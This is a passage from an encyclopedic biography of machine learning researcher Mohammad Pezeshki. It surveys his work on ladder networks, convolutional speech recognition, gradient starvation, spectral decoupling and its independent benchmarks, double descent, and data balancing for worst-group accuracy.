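# Mohammad Pezeshki: education, doctoral research at Mila and work at Meta FAIR

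## Education and first research projects

Mohammad Pezeshki is a machine learning researcher who earned an undergraduate degree in Tehran, did graduate work in Montreal at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, and later joined FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory. Pezeshki is best known for the theory of gradient starvation, an account of why a neural network that has found one easy feature may never learn others. A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the answer, such as the shape or colour of a digit. That theory and most of the later papers are about how a network can fit its training data and still fail on new data.

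A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a photograph, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer and converts these scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on one photograph is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer, so it is large for a confident mistake and close to zero for a confident correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), applies gradient descent to the average loss over the training examples.

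A training set might contain 100 photographs of cows and camels, 95 of which show a cow on grass or a camel on sand, while the other five have the backgrounds swapped. If z is the logit in favour of the correct animal, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). It is 0.69 at z = 0, where the classifier is guessing, 0.13 at z = 2 and 0.007 at z = 5. A network that uses only the background can bring the loss on the 95 photographs arbitrarily close to zero, and a large network can then memorize the other five from incidental details such as a fence post or a shadow. The average loss is then almost zero, but the network will still classify a cow on a beach as a camel. The link between background and animal is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but breaks elsewhere. The abstract of a later paper on Mila's *Mohammad Pezeshki* page describes the same problem. Once memorization has brought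 the training loss to zero, training no longer pushes the network towards patterns that generalize.

### From Tehran to Montreal

Pezeshki's personal page lists a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Tehran Polytechnic (officially Amirkabir University of Technology), a master's in computer science from Université de Montréal, and then doctoral study at Mila. The page gives no dates, but two papers from December 2013 list an Amirkabir address and a report dated 1 January 2015 lists a Montreal one, so Pezeshki probably moved between those dates.

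Pezeshki names the mathematician Guillaume Lajoie and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as his doctoral supervisors, and Aaron Courville and Doina Precup as close collaborators. Courville may have played a larger part in the early years than that suggests. The publication index dblp lists him as a co-author of six of Pezeshki's papers between 2015 and 2021, while Lajoie first appears as a co-author in 2020.

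It is unclear who supervised the master's degree, since Pezeshki does not name a supervisor. On 5 February 2026, dblp had no entry for a thesis. Pezeshki's personal page still lists Pezeshki as a PhD student, but the newest paper on it is a preprint from December 2021. By December 2025, Mila's French-language directory entry, *Mohammad Pezeshki*, listed Pezeshki as a research collaborator. The date of the doctorate is therefore unclear.

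Both Tehran papers examine what individual units represent in a trained deep belief network, a stack of two-layer networks that learn one at a time, each from the output of the one below. The network can turn an image into a short code and the code back into an image. In *Deep Belief Networks for Image Denoising*, Keyvanrad, Pezeshki and Homayounpour (2013) trained such a network on handwritten digits, some clean and some with added random noise. They then fed it a clean and a noisy version of each digit and measured how much each of the 100 units in the top layer changed between the two. They classed units with an average change above 0.9 as noise units. To clean an image, they fixed those units at their average value for clean images and ran the network in reverse to produce the cleaned image.

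The mean squared error fell 65.9%, from 0.0966 to 0.0329. Most of that reduction came from passing the noisy image up and down the network, which lowered the error to 0.0416 without changing any units.

Pezeshki, Gholami and Nickabadi (2013), in *Distinction between features extracted using Deep Belief Networks*, applied the same idea to photographs of faces with digits printed over them. They looked for the units that responded to digits, neutralized them, and used the network to reconstruct the face. They presented a row of pictures as evidence and reported no error figure. Throughout his later career, Pezeshki returned to the problem of which features a network has separated and which of them matter for the task.

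Pezeshki's first Montreal paper, *Sequence Modeling using Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), is a short single-author report. Pezeshki trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, on 375 frames of a man walking. After 50 real frames, the network continued the walk by using each prediction as the next input. Pezeshki judged the result by eye and could not tell it from the real data.

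### Taking the ladder network apart

Pezeshki's next project was a much larger study of the ladder network, a design for semi-supervised learning. Because unlabelled images are cheaper than labelled ones, semi-supervised learning tries to use a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Valpola (2014) proposed the ladder network in *From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning*, and in 2015 Antti Rasmus and colleagues used it to reach an error of 1.13% on the MNIST handwritten digits with only 100 labels. The design had many interlocking parts, and it was hard to tell which of them accounted for the results. In *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture*, Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues (2015) removed or replaced the parts one by one. They presented the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016.

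A ladder network runs every image through the same layers twice. The clean pass leaves the activations (the numbers that each layer hands to the next) alone. The noisy pass adds random noise to the input and to every hidden layer. A decoder then works its way down from the top layer, and at each level it tries to recover the clean activations from the noisy ones. Training lowers a single sum:

cost = −Σ log P(ỹ = y\* | x) + Σ λ_l ‖ẑ_l − z_l‖²

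The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the labelled images, where x is the image, ỹ the prediction from the noisy pass and y\* the true label. The second term, which needs no labels, compares the clean activations z_l of layer l with the decoder's reconstruction ẑ_l, after some rescaling, and λ_l sets that layer's weight. At test time, the prediction comes from the clean pass.

At each level, the decoder receives one signal from the level above and another from the same level of the noisy pass, through a lateral connection. Valpola used these connections so that the upper layers would not have to represent every detail. Without them, everything the decoder needs to reconstruct the image, including the slant and thickness of a stroke, has to pass through the top layer, which should hold little more than the identity of the digit. A small function called the combinator merges the two signals.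 The original combinator adds a weighted sum of both signals and their product to a similar sum passed through an S-shaped function.

The test was permutation-invariant MNIST, in which the model may not use information about which pixels are neighbours. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned each variant's settings separately and ran each variant ten times with different random seeds. The average test errors, in per cent, were as follows.

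| Variant | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 25.80 | 8.73 | 1.18 |
| Plain network with noise in each layer | 23.03 | 6.11 | 0.82 |
| Original ladder network | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| Noise in the first layer only | 1.86 | 1.38 | 0.73 |
| Reconstruction of the first layer only | 1.69 | 1.05 | 0.61 |
| Both restrictions | 1.86 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Both restrictions, no lateral connections | 16.39 | 5.25 | 0.82 |
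| Combinator cut down to a weighted sum | 5.03 | 2.77 | 0.85 |
| Best new combinator | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.57 |

The evidence for the lateral connections comes from the two rows with both restrictions, which differ only in whether they have these connections. With 100 labels, removing the connections raises the error from 1.86% to 16.39%. With all 60,000 labels, it raises the error by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Reconstruction adds little once every image has a label, and the tuning results support this. Tuning set the reconstruction weights to zero for every layer except the input in the original ladder, and for all layers in the version without lateral connections. That version therefore became the plain network with noise, which is why both have an error of 0.82%.

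Noise matters most when labels are plentiful. In that case, adding it to a plain network cuts the error from 1.18% to 0.82%, which closes more than three-fifths of the gap to the full ladder network. With 100 labels, it barely helps. The team attributes the benefit to noise in the layers acting as a regularizer, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely, much as dropout does by switching off random units.

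For semi-supervised tasks, Pezeshki and colleagues rank the lateral connections as most important, followed by noise and then the choice of combinator. The experiments seem to support the first ranking but do not fully settle the order of the other two. Reducing the combinator to a weighted sum hurts performance more in every column of results than confining the noise to the first layer, but the comparison is uneven because no variant removes noise from the ladder altogether.

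The team's own combinator is a tiny neural network that takes the lateral signal, the vertical signal and their product as inputs. It achieved the record error rates of the time: 0.57% with all labels, 0.97% with 1,000 and 1.0% with 100. Each came from a differently shaped version of the combinator, but a single version with three hidden layers of two units each did almost as well, with 0.58%, 0.98% and 1.00%. The improvement over the original ladder is small, and the variants that failed are more useful for understanding why the ladder worked.

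### Speech recognition without recurrence

In the mid-2010s, end-to-end speech recognition systems, which learn to convert sound directly into symbols, relied on recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have a built-in memory cell. Recurrent networks process a recording frame by frame, so they cannot start on frame 200 before finishing frame 199. Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues (2017) tried to do without recurrence in *Towards End-to-End Speech Recognition with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which they first presented at the Interspeech conference in 2016.

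Their recognizer treats the recording as a picture, with time along one axis and frequency along the other, and slides small filters over it. Each filter covers three frequency bands and five frames. The recognizer stacks ten layers of these filters, so each output of the tenth layer depends on 41 consecutive frames, and the computer can process all frames in parallel. Three ordinary layers follow.

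A recording has far more frames than phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and the training target lists the phonemes but not where each one begins. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) trains a network without this timing information. At every frame, the network gives a probability to each phoneme label and to an extra blank symbol. A fixed rule then turns any string of frame labels into a phoneme sequence by merging repeats and then deleting blanks. Both "a a b b c" and "blank a blank b c" become "a b c". The probability of "a b c" is the sum of the probabilities of all the frame strings that reduce to it, and training raises that sum for the correct transcript. There are far too many strings to list, so an algorithm computes the total by reusing partial sums.

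On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, the model had a phoneme error rate of 18.2%. The baselines, which the team took from earlier work, had error rates of 18.6% for a three-layer bidirectional LSTM, 18.4% for a five-layer one, and 18.3% for a variant with its own language model. A 0.1-point lead on 192 test sentences is no evidence that convolution is better, but the experiment does show that phoneme recognition at this level did not need recurrence. In the team's set-up, the convolutional model also trained 2.5 times faster than an LSTM of about the same size.

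Increasing the number of convolutional layers from six to eight reduced the error from 21.2% to 19.8%, while narrowing the filters from five frames to three raised it by 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues suspected that letters would be harder for such a model to predict because they depend more on distant context, but did not test this.

### Zoneout, Theano and negative momentum

Pezeshki was also a co-author on three projects that other people led. *Zoneout* (Krueger, Maharaj et al., 2016), which had ten authors, proposed a regularizer for recurrent networks. Dropout sets random units to zero during training, which erases part of a recurrent network's memory. Zoneout instead makes random units keep their value from the previous time step, so information still passes through. When predicting text character by character on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of a million words, an LSTM with zoneout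 needed 1.252 bits per character, compared with 1.286 with a recurrent form of dropout and 1.356 with no regularizer. In word prediction, zoneout was not competitive alone and helped only when combined with ordinary dropout, lowering perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) from 78.4 to 77.4.

Much of this research, including the speech recognizer, used the software Theano. Theano took a mathematical expression written in Python, derived its gradients automatically, and compiled the result into fast code for ordinary or graphics processors. *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016) describes the system and lists more than a hundred authors alphabetically, including Pezeshki, so the list does not show who wrote what. Development began in 2008 and ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023).

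The work on negative momentum came later and is closer to the doctoral research. It concerns generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Each network improves at the other's expense, and training tends to circle the point of balance without reaching it. Momentum adds a fraction β of the last step to the next one, and practitioners normally choose a positive β to speed up training. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) instead makes β negative, which works like friction. Pezeshki was the third of its seven authors. The paper proves that, in a simple game where the players' interests are exactly opposed, their distance from the balance point shrinks at a steady rate if they move in turn and one of them uses β = −½. Without momentum, the players never settle if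 they move in turn, and they drift ever further away if they move at the same time.

In experiments on small images, Gidel and colleagues found that negative momentum for the discriminator generally produced better images, but they used the saturating loss, a difficult training objective that practitioners mostly avoid. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) later generalized their method by allowing the momentum coefficient β to be a complex number. The approach treats training as a dynamical system, a research interest that Pezeshki singles out on a personal page.

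## Doctoral research on what networks learn first

In the doctoral research, Pezeshki applied this dynamical view to ordinary classifiers to find out which features a network learns first and what then happens to the others. Pezeshki obtained the first results as part of a team led by Remi Tachet des Combes of Microsoft Research Montreal, where Pezeshki also had an affiliation in 2018. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the team solved the equations of training exactly for a small network and named one of the effects they found "gradient starvation".

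### Frequent features and rare ones

The exact solutions depend on strong assumptions. The network has one hidden layer and sorts inputs into two classes. The data are linearly separable, which means that a flat boundary can divide the classes, and for the main result each class consists of copies of a single example. With suitable starting weights, the logit u for the correct class then grows at the rate

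u′ = 2‖x‖ · u · 1/(1 + e^u)

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input. Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because the last factor shrinks towards zero. The network's confidence therefore follows an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve, and its error stays level, drops quickly and levels off again. Practitioners often see such curves. Larger inputs and more frequent classes reach a given confidence sooner.

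The network's confidence grows slowly late in training because of the cross-entropy loss. With the hinge loss, an alternative, the gradient with respect to the network's output stays constant until an example reaches a fixed score, then drops to zero. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that a network trained with the hinge loss becomes confident much faster.

To study features within one class, the team supposed that every dog picture contains feature A, that only a fraction λ of them also contain feature B, and that cat pictures contain neither. Either feature alone is enough to identify a dog. Training stops once the network gives every dog picture a probability of at least 1 − δ of being a dog. For a picture that contains only B, the theorem puts a ceiling on that probability:

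P(dog) ≤ 1 / (1 + ((1 − δ)/δ)^(−λ))

If B appears in a tenth of the dog pictures and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the ceiling is 72%. If B appears in one picture in a hundred, the ceiling is 52%, barely better than a guess. Frequency alone accounts for the ceiling, since B takes part in only a fraction λ of the updates. Starvation lowers the true figure further, because the network can learn B only from pictures that also contain A, and the error on those pictures shrinks soonest.

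The team trained a standard deep network on photographs in which they had brightened the dogs and darkened the cats. It classified modified test images perfectly but got only 43.2% of unmodified ones right, which is worse than chance. The network clearly relied on brightness, but the experiment does not establish that frequency was the reason, because brightness is also much simpler to compute than the shape of an ear.

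Tachet des Combes and colleagues called the assumption of one example per class extremely simplifying. They also thought starvation could be useful, because a network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual examples.

### How one feature starves another

Pezeshki then led a more general study with Kaba and other colleagues, *Gradient Starvation*, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They replaced frequency with a broader notion of strength and proved that a strong feature can hold back a weaker one.

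The margin, m, is the logit in favour of the correct answer. The training signal, which is how strongly gradient descent still pushes m upwards, is the steepness of the loss curve log(1 + e^(−m)), or 1/(1 + e^m). It is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and about 0.007 at m = 5. If a network has used grass and sand to bring its cow and camel photographs to a margin of 5, the signal for learning the animals' shapes is about 75 times weaker than at the start, even though shape is just as informative as before.

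To turn this into a theorem, the team first replaced the network with a linear approximation. In an extremely wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the logits change in proportion to the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel regime, and in it

ŷ = Φθ

where ŷ lists the logits of the training examples, θ lists the changes in the weights since the start, and Φ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight.

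The next step defines a feature. Let Y be a diagonal matrix of the labels, each +1 or −1. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix YΦ into independent directions:

YΦ = USVᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, which here means a direction in weight space. The diagonal entry s_j of S is the strength of feature j, and column j of U gives the weight of that feature in each example. The network's responses to the features are z = UᵀYŷ, and z_j measures how far it has learned feature j.

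The loss is the cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the weights (λ is now the strength of the penalty). No simple formula gives its minimum, so the team rewrote the problem with one variable α_i for each training example. At the minimum, α_i equals the training signal 1/(1 + e^m) for that example. The variables evolve as

dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) α US²Uᵀ]

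where η is the learning rate. The matrix US²Uᵀ couples the examples. The coupling vanishes if all features have the same strength, or if each feature belongs to a single example. Otherwise a change in one example's signal changes the signals of others.

When α stops changing, the responses are

z\* = (1/λ) S²Uᵀα\*

The final response to feature 2 is therefore its squared strength times a weighted sum of the training signals that remain. If feature 1 becomes stronger, it raises the margins of the examples it helps to classify, including those from which the network could have learned feature 2. Their signals fall, and z₂ falls with them although s₂ is unchanged. For two features that overlap slightly, with feature 1 the stronger, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues proved that

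dz₂\*/d(s₁²) < 0

and they took this inequality as the definition of gradient starvation. Pezeshki's web summary of the work, also titled *Gradient Starvation*, gives it as dz₂/ds₁ < 0, which amounts to the same thing because s₁ is positive.

The proof covers a linearized network with two classes and two features, and it holds only approximately, for small overlaps. The team argued that the reasoning extends to more features and classes, and ran all its experiments on ordinary networks outside the linear regime. A feature in the theorem is a direction in weight space that depends on the training set and the starting weights. Properties such as "colour" or "shape" may not each correspond to one such direction, so the theorem makes the usual account in terms of these properties plausible but does not prove it.

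In addition to the theory, a small experiment supports the account. The team trained a two-layer network on points that form two interlocking crescents. When the crescents' horizontal ranges overlapped slightly, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When a small shift separated those ranges, it learned a nearly straight boundary that depended only on horizontal position and passed very close to the points. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

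### Spectral decoupling

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, drops the penalty on the weights and penalizes the logits instead:

L = Σ log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) Σ m²

Since the label is +1 or −1, the squared margin equals the squared logit. With λ = 0.1, the penalty pushes the margin m down with a gradient of size 0.1m, while the cross-entropy pushes it up with a gradient of size 1/(1 + e^m). The two balance near m = 1.6, where the cross-entropy gradient is about 0.16, roughly 24 times its value at m = 5.

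At the balance point the penalty cancels that signal exactly, so the surviving signal is only part of the explanation. The other part is how the network can still reduce the loss on a low-margin example. It can rely more on a feature it has already learned, or it can learn a new one. Relying more on the old feature pushes other examples past the balance point, where the penalty outweighs the gain. Learning a new feature avoids much of that penalty.

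The equations express the same idea. With the new penalty, the strengths cancel and the coupling matrix disappears:

dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ]

With spectral decoupling, the output for each training example settles independently of the others, and in the linear theory all examples reach the same margin. The network's final response to a feature then depends on how consistently the feature lines up with the labels across the training set, not on the feature's strength. On the crescents, the method restored the curved boundary.

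The penalty also made image classifiers harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to the input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on such altered images rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed (92.8% and 92.9%). The team chose the penalty strength based on the average of the two accuracies.

### Colored MNIST and CelebA

Colored MNIST is a harder test because its main shortcut, colour, reverses between training and testing. The network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The images are red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

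| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Risk extrapolation | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The differences among the three specialized methods are about as large as the variation between runs. Spectral decoupling needs less information than the other two because it pools the two training sets, while invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation compare them to find out which patterns stay stable.

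However, the team tuned the settings of every method on the test set. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues wrote that this is not valid in general and that the result only shows a degree of control over which features a network learns. Pezeshki calls it "cheating" in his web summary. A developer who saw only the training images would probably reject a network that scores 70% on them, because colour alone would give 80 to 90%. The team noticed that the best time to switch on the penalty was when ordinary overfitting begins, which might offer a way to tune without the test set.

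The network trained with spectral decoupling still uses colour. On blank images that carried only the misleading colour, ordinary training and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, which means that both networks had learned the colour rule. Invariant risk minimization scored 49.6%, as expected from a network that ignores colour. The ordinary network's predictions had an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of zero, meaning complete certainty even when they were wrong. With spectral decoupling, the entropy was 0.41. Because that network's colour-based predictions are less certain, a digit's shape can override them.

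The other main test was to distinguish blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, and ordinary training classified only 40.35% of them correctly. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. Group DRO, which trains directly on the worst-performing group but requires a group label for each image, reached 87.78% on that group.

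The CelebA result is weaker evidence for the theory than its size suggests. The team used a modified penalty, (λ/2)‖ŷ − γ‖², which pulls the logits towards a target γ instead of zero. They tuned λ and γ separately for each hair colour because blond images were much rarer than dark ones, so some of the gain may come from correcting that imbalance rather than from decoupling features. They also chose the four values that gave the best worst-group accuracy, which requires gender labels for at least the images used in tuning.

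### Independent tests of the remedy

Other groups have since compared spectral decoupling with rival methods. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) gave each method the same architecture and the same search for settings, and measured accuracy averaged over groups. Spectral decoupling was the best of the eight methods on CelebA, with 88.6% against 80.3% for ordinary training. It also came first on a set of questions about images, with 46.9% against 44.8%, though both results come from single runs. On digits with seven misleading cues at once, including background colour, texture and nearby shapes, it scored 41.3%, against 42.0% for ordinary training. Another method, Learning from Failure, which trains a second network to find the examples that break the shortcut, scored 56.6%.

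Shrestha and colleagues also criticized the common practice of tuning on the test distribution, a criticism that applies directly to the Colored MNIST result. On CelebA, they found that methods generally improved on blond hair but got worse on other hair, which looks more like a shift toward predicting blond than better recognition.

*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) was more favourable. It tested networks that have to work at several hospitals, using images of tissue slides, and recommended spectral decoupling for all neural networks intended for clinical use. That seems too sweeping given the uneven benchmark results, although trying the method requires no extra computation.

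*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper and the largest of these comparisons, tested twelve methods, with the spectral decoupling penalty fixed at 0.1. Spectral decoupling is the only one of the twelve that needs neither labels for the bias nor a second model to detect it. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.10% on Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the species, but 58.56% on UrbanCars, which has two misleading cues, and 52.10% on a version of CelebA. The best method without bias labels scored 95.90%, 80.80% and 84.88% on the same three datasets. On ImageNet-9 with objects pasted onto random backgrounds, spectral decoupling came second with 88.92%.

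The drop from 83.24% to 52.10% on CelebA suggests that the original figure depended heavily on tuning, but the two experiments also used different networks and versions of the data. Group DRO fell even further, to 48.88%, so the benchmark's settings may have lowered the scores of several methods. Sarridis and colleagues did not include ordinary training in their results, so we can't tell how much spectral decoupling improved on it. The tests support spectral decoupling as an easy first attempt when there is one misleading cue and some way to tune the penalty, but the case for using it with several cues at once is weak.

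### Gradient starvation in recent research

Some of the newest work measures gradients directly, which is more relevant to the theory than measuring accuracy. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) describes networks that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images, about linked items. The researchers tracked the gradients reaching the part of the network that handled each kind. The dominant kind quickly reduced the shared error, and the gradient for the weaker visual data then faded. Giving each kind of data its own training objective prevented this. The result is close to what the theory predicts for features, but it concerns whole data sources.

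*Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) gives more qualified support. In this study, a drone detector for thermal images lost its ability to find large targets during later training. The researchers probed the gradients and found that large targets no longer provided any positive signal, while strong gradients from small targets dominated the parts of the network that both share. They called this "scale-conditioned gradient imbalance" and presented it as a refinement of starvation. In Pezeshki's theory the signal disappears because the network already classifies the examples well, whereas here the training data no longer supplied it. The researchers' remedy was to replay old examples.

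*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the idea to language models, citing Pezeshki's work. It argues that common words and stock phrases use up the training effort before a model learns the rare words that determine the meaning. This emphasis on frequency makes the argument closer to the 2018 paper than to the later theorem.

The term "gradient starvation" now has a second meaning. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses it for a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several answers to a prompt and earns a reward of one or zero for each. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. This happened in 69% of groups of four answers in one training run. The problem does not involve one feature blocking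 another, so the result is not evidence for or against Pezeshki's theory.

### When slow features arrive late

After studying gradient starvation, in which a network may never learn some features, Pezeshki worked on features that networks learn late. Test error normally falls during training and then rises as the network overfits, but in epoch-wise double descent it falls again if training continues. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues explained this pattern in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021), using a model simple enough to solve.

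In the model, a "teacher" produces numerical labels from hidden inputs by a linear rule, with or without added noise. A linear "student" learns from those labels but sees a distorted version of the inputs, in which some directions are stretched and others shrunk. It learns the stretched directions quickly and the shrunk ones slowly. Its test error at any moment is

½(1 + Q − 2R)

where R measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's and Q measures their size. Early in training, the fast features raise R and the error falls. The student then starts to overfit with those features, so Q grows without a matching gain in R and the error rises. Later the slow features begin to contribute, R climbs again and the error falls for the second time. If the slow features are slow enough, the second fall never comes within any practical training time.

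Strong weight decay lets the student learn the fast features without overfitting, moderate weight decay gives a single fall and rise in test error, and weak weight decay gives double descent. The team found a similar pattern in results averaged over 50 runs of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomized. Only the shapes of the curves match, and Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues acknowledged that capturing finer details would require nonlinear models with several layers. They also credited two earlier papers, by Heckel and Yilmaz and by Stephenson and Lee, with much the same explanation. To this they added formulas for R and Q over time, derived with the replica method from statistical physics.

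The result means that stopping training at the first rise in test error can be premature. Unlike in gradient starvation, the student here learns the slow features eventually, because it minimizes squared error, which does not fade the way cross-entropy does. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues left for future work the case in which the fast features bring the training loss to zero and make the slow ones practically impossible to learn.

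They mentioned grokking as a related puzzle, in which a network memorizes its training data and much later suddenly begins to generalize. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou, Pezeshki and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic. They found that oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps, measured with a Fourier transform, helped predict whether a network would generalize within 10,000 steps. When the paper appeared in June 2023, Pezeshki's listed affiliation was Meta AI Research.

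## The move to Meta FAIR and research on spurious correlations

Pezeshki's first known connection with FAIR was an internship in Montreal, when the lab was called Facebook AI Research. Pezeshki worked on *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* by Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) during the internship, according to a footnote in the conference version, which gives a Mila address for Pezeshki. The grokking paper of June 2023 lists Meta as Pezeshki's affiliation, so the job there probably began between late 2021 and mid-2023. The 2024 conference version of *Discovering Environments with XRM* by Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) lists FAIR by name and gives a Meta email address.

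It is unclear whether Pezeshki still worked at Meta in 2026. The 2025 conference version of *Compositional Risk Minimization* by Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) still lists Pezeshki at Meta FAIR. Mila's directory entry of December 2025 names no employer, but a research collaborator could also hold a job elsewhere.

dblp lists two senior FAIR researchers as repeat co-authors with Pezeshki. David Lopez-Paz, who was at the Paris laboratory in 2021 and had helped devise invariant risk minimization, co-wrote the papers on data balancing, XRM and memorization, along with two 2025 papers on language models. Pascal Vincent co-wrote the papers on XRM, memorization and compositional risk minimization, and one 2025 paper on language models. According to Meta AI's profile, Vincent is a research scientist at FAIR in Montreal and a founding member of Mila who completed a doctorate under Bengio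 in 2004.

### Balancing groups by discarding data

Researchers who study spurious correlations usually divide a dataset into groups, one for each combination of a class and an attribute, such as blond men in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any of these groups. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky, Pezeshki and Lopez-Paz noticed that the groups in four popular benchmarks differ greatly in size. In Waterbirds, for example, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. They asked whether evening out the group sizes would work as well as specialized methods.

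Two of the benchmarks, CelebA and Waterbirds, consist of images, and the other two, MultiNLI and CivilComments, consist of text. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "no" and "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the classifier detects toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

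Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried two ways of balancing the data. Subsampling discards examples at random until every class, or every group, is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws those from small classes or groups more often. They compared these mainly with group DRO and Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as the exceptions to the shortcut, and then trains a new network with those examples repeated many times. They tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

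| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
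| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Subsampling groups came within two points of group DRO on average, although it used only about 3% of the CelebA images and 5% of the Waterbirds images. It also took five minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39. On MultiNLI, however, group DRO led by more than eight points. The team attributes this to negation words appearing in only a small part of that dataset, which means a classifier has to learn other features anyway and balancing discards a lot of data to fix a mild problem. Subsampling classes did worse than no balancing, perhaps because it can discard most of an already tiny group.

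Discarding data has an advantage over reweighting, most easily seen in a linear classifier. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, long training moves it as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Reweighting does not change where those examples lie, so it has no lasting effect without weight decay or early stopping. Discarding examples can move the boundary by removing the nearest ones. The deep networks behaved similarly. With weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighted groups and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampled groups.

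*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) adds a proof that balancing the groups lowers worst-group error for support vector machines, which produce the same kind of boundary. The result holds when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large group then contains more extreme examples than a small one, and the boundary depends on those examples.

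Balancing has also done well in newer tests. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, compared ordinary training on balanced groups with group DRO. Balancing scored 74.5% against 71.3% on a version of UrbanCars, and 75.7% against 74.1% on MetaShift, a set of photographs with varying contexts. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, training on a randomly chosen, group-balanced tenth of the data gave 92.7%, slightly more than the 91.4% they quote for group DRO.

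However, every figure in the 2021 comparison depends on group labels in the validation set, the held-out data used to choose settings. When the team chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. A method therefore works without group labels only if it doesn't need them in validation either.

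### Finding groups without labels

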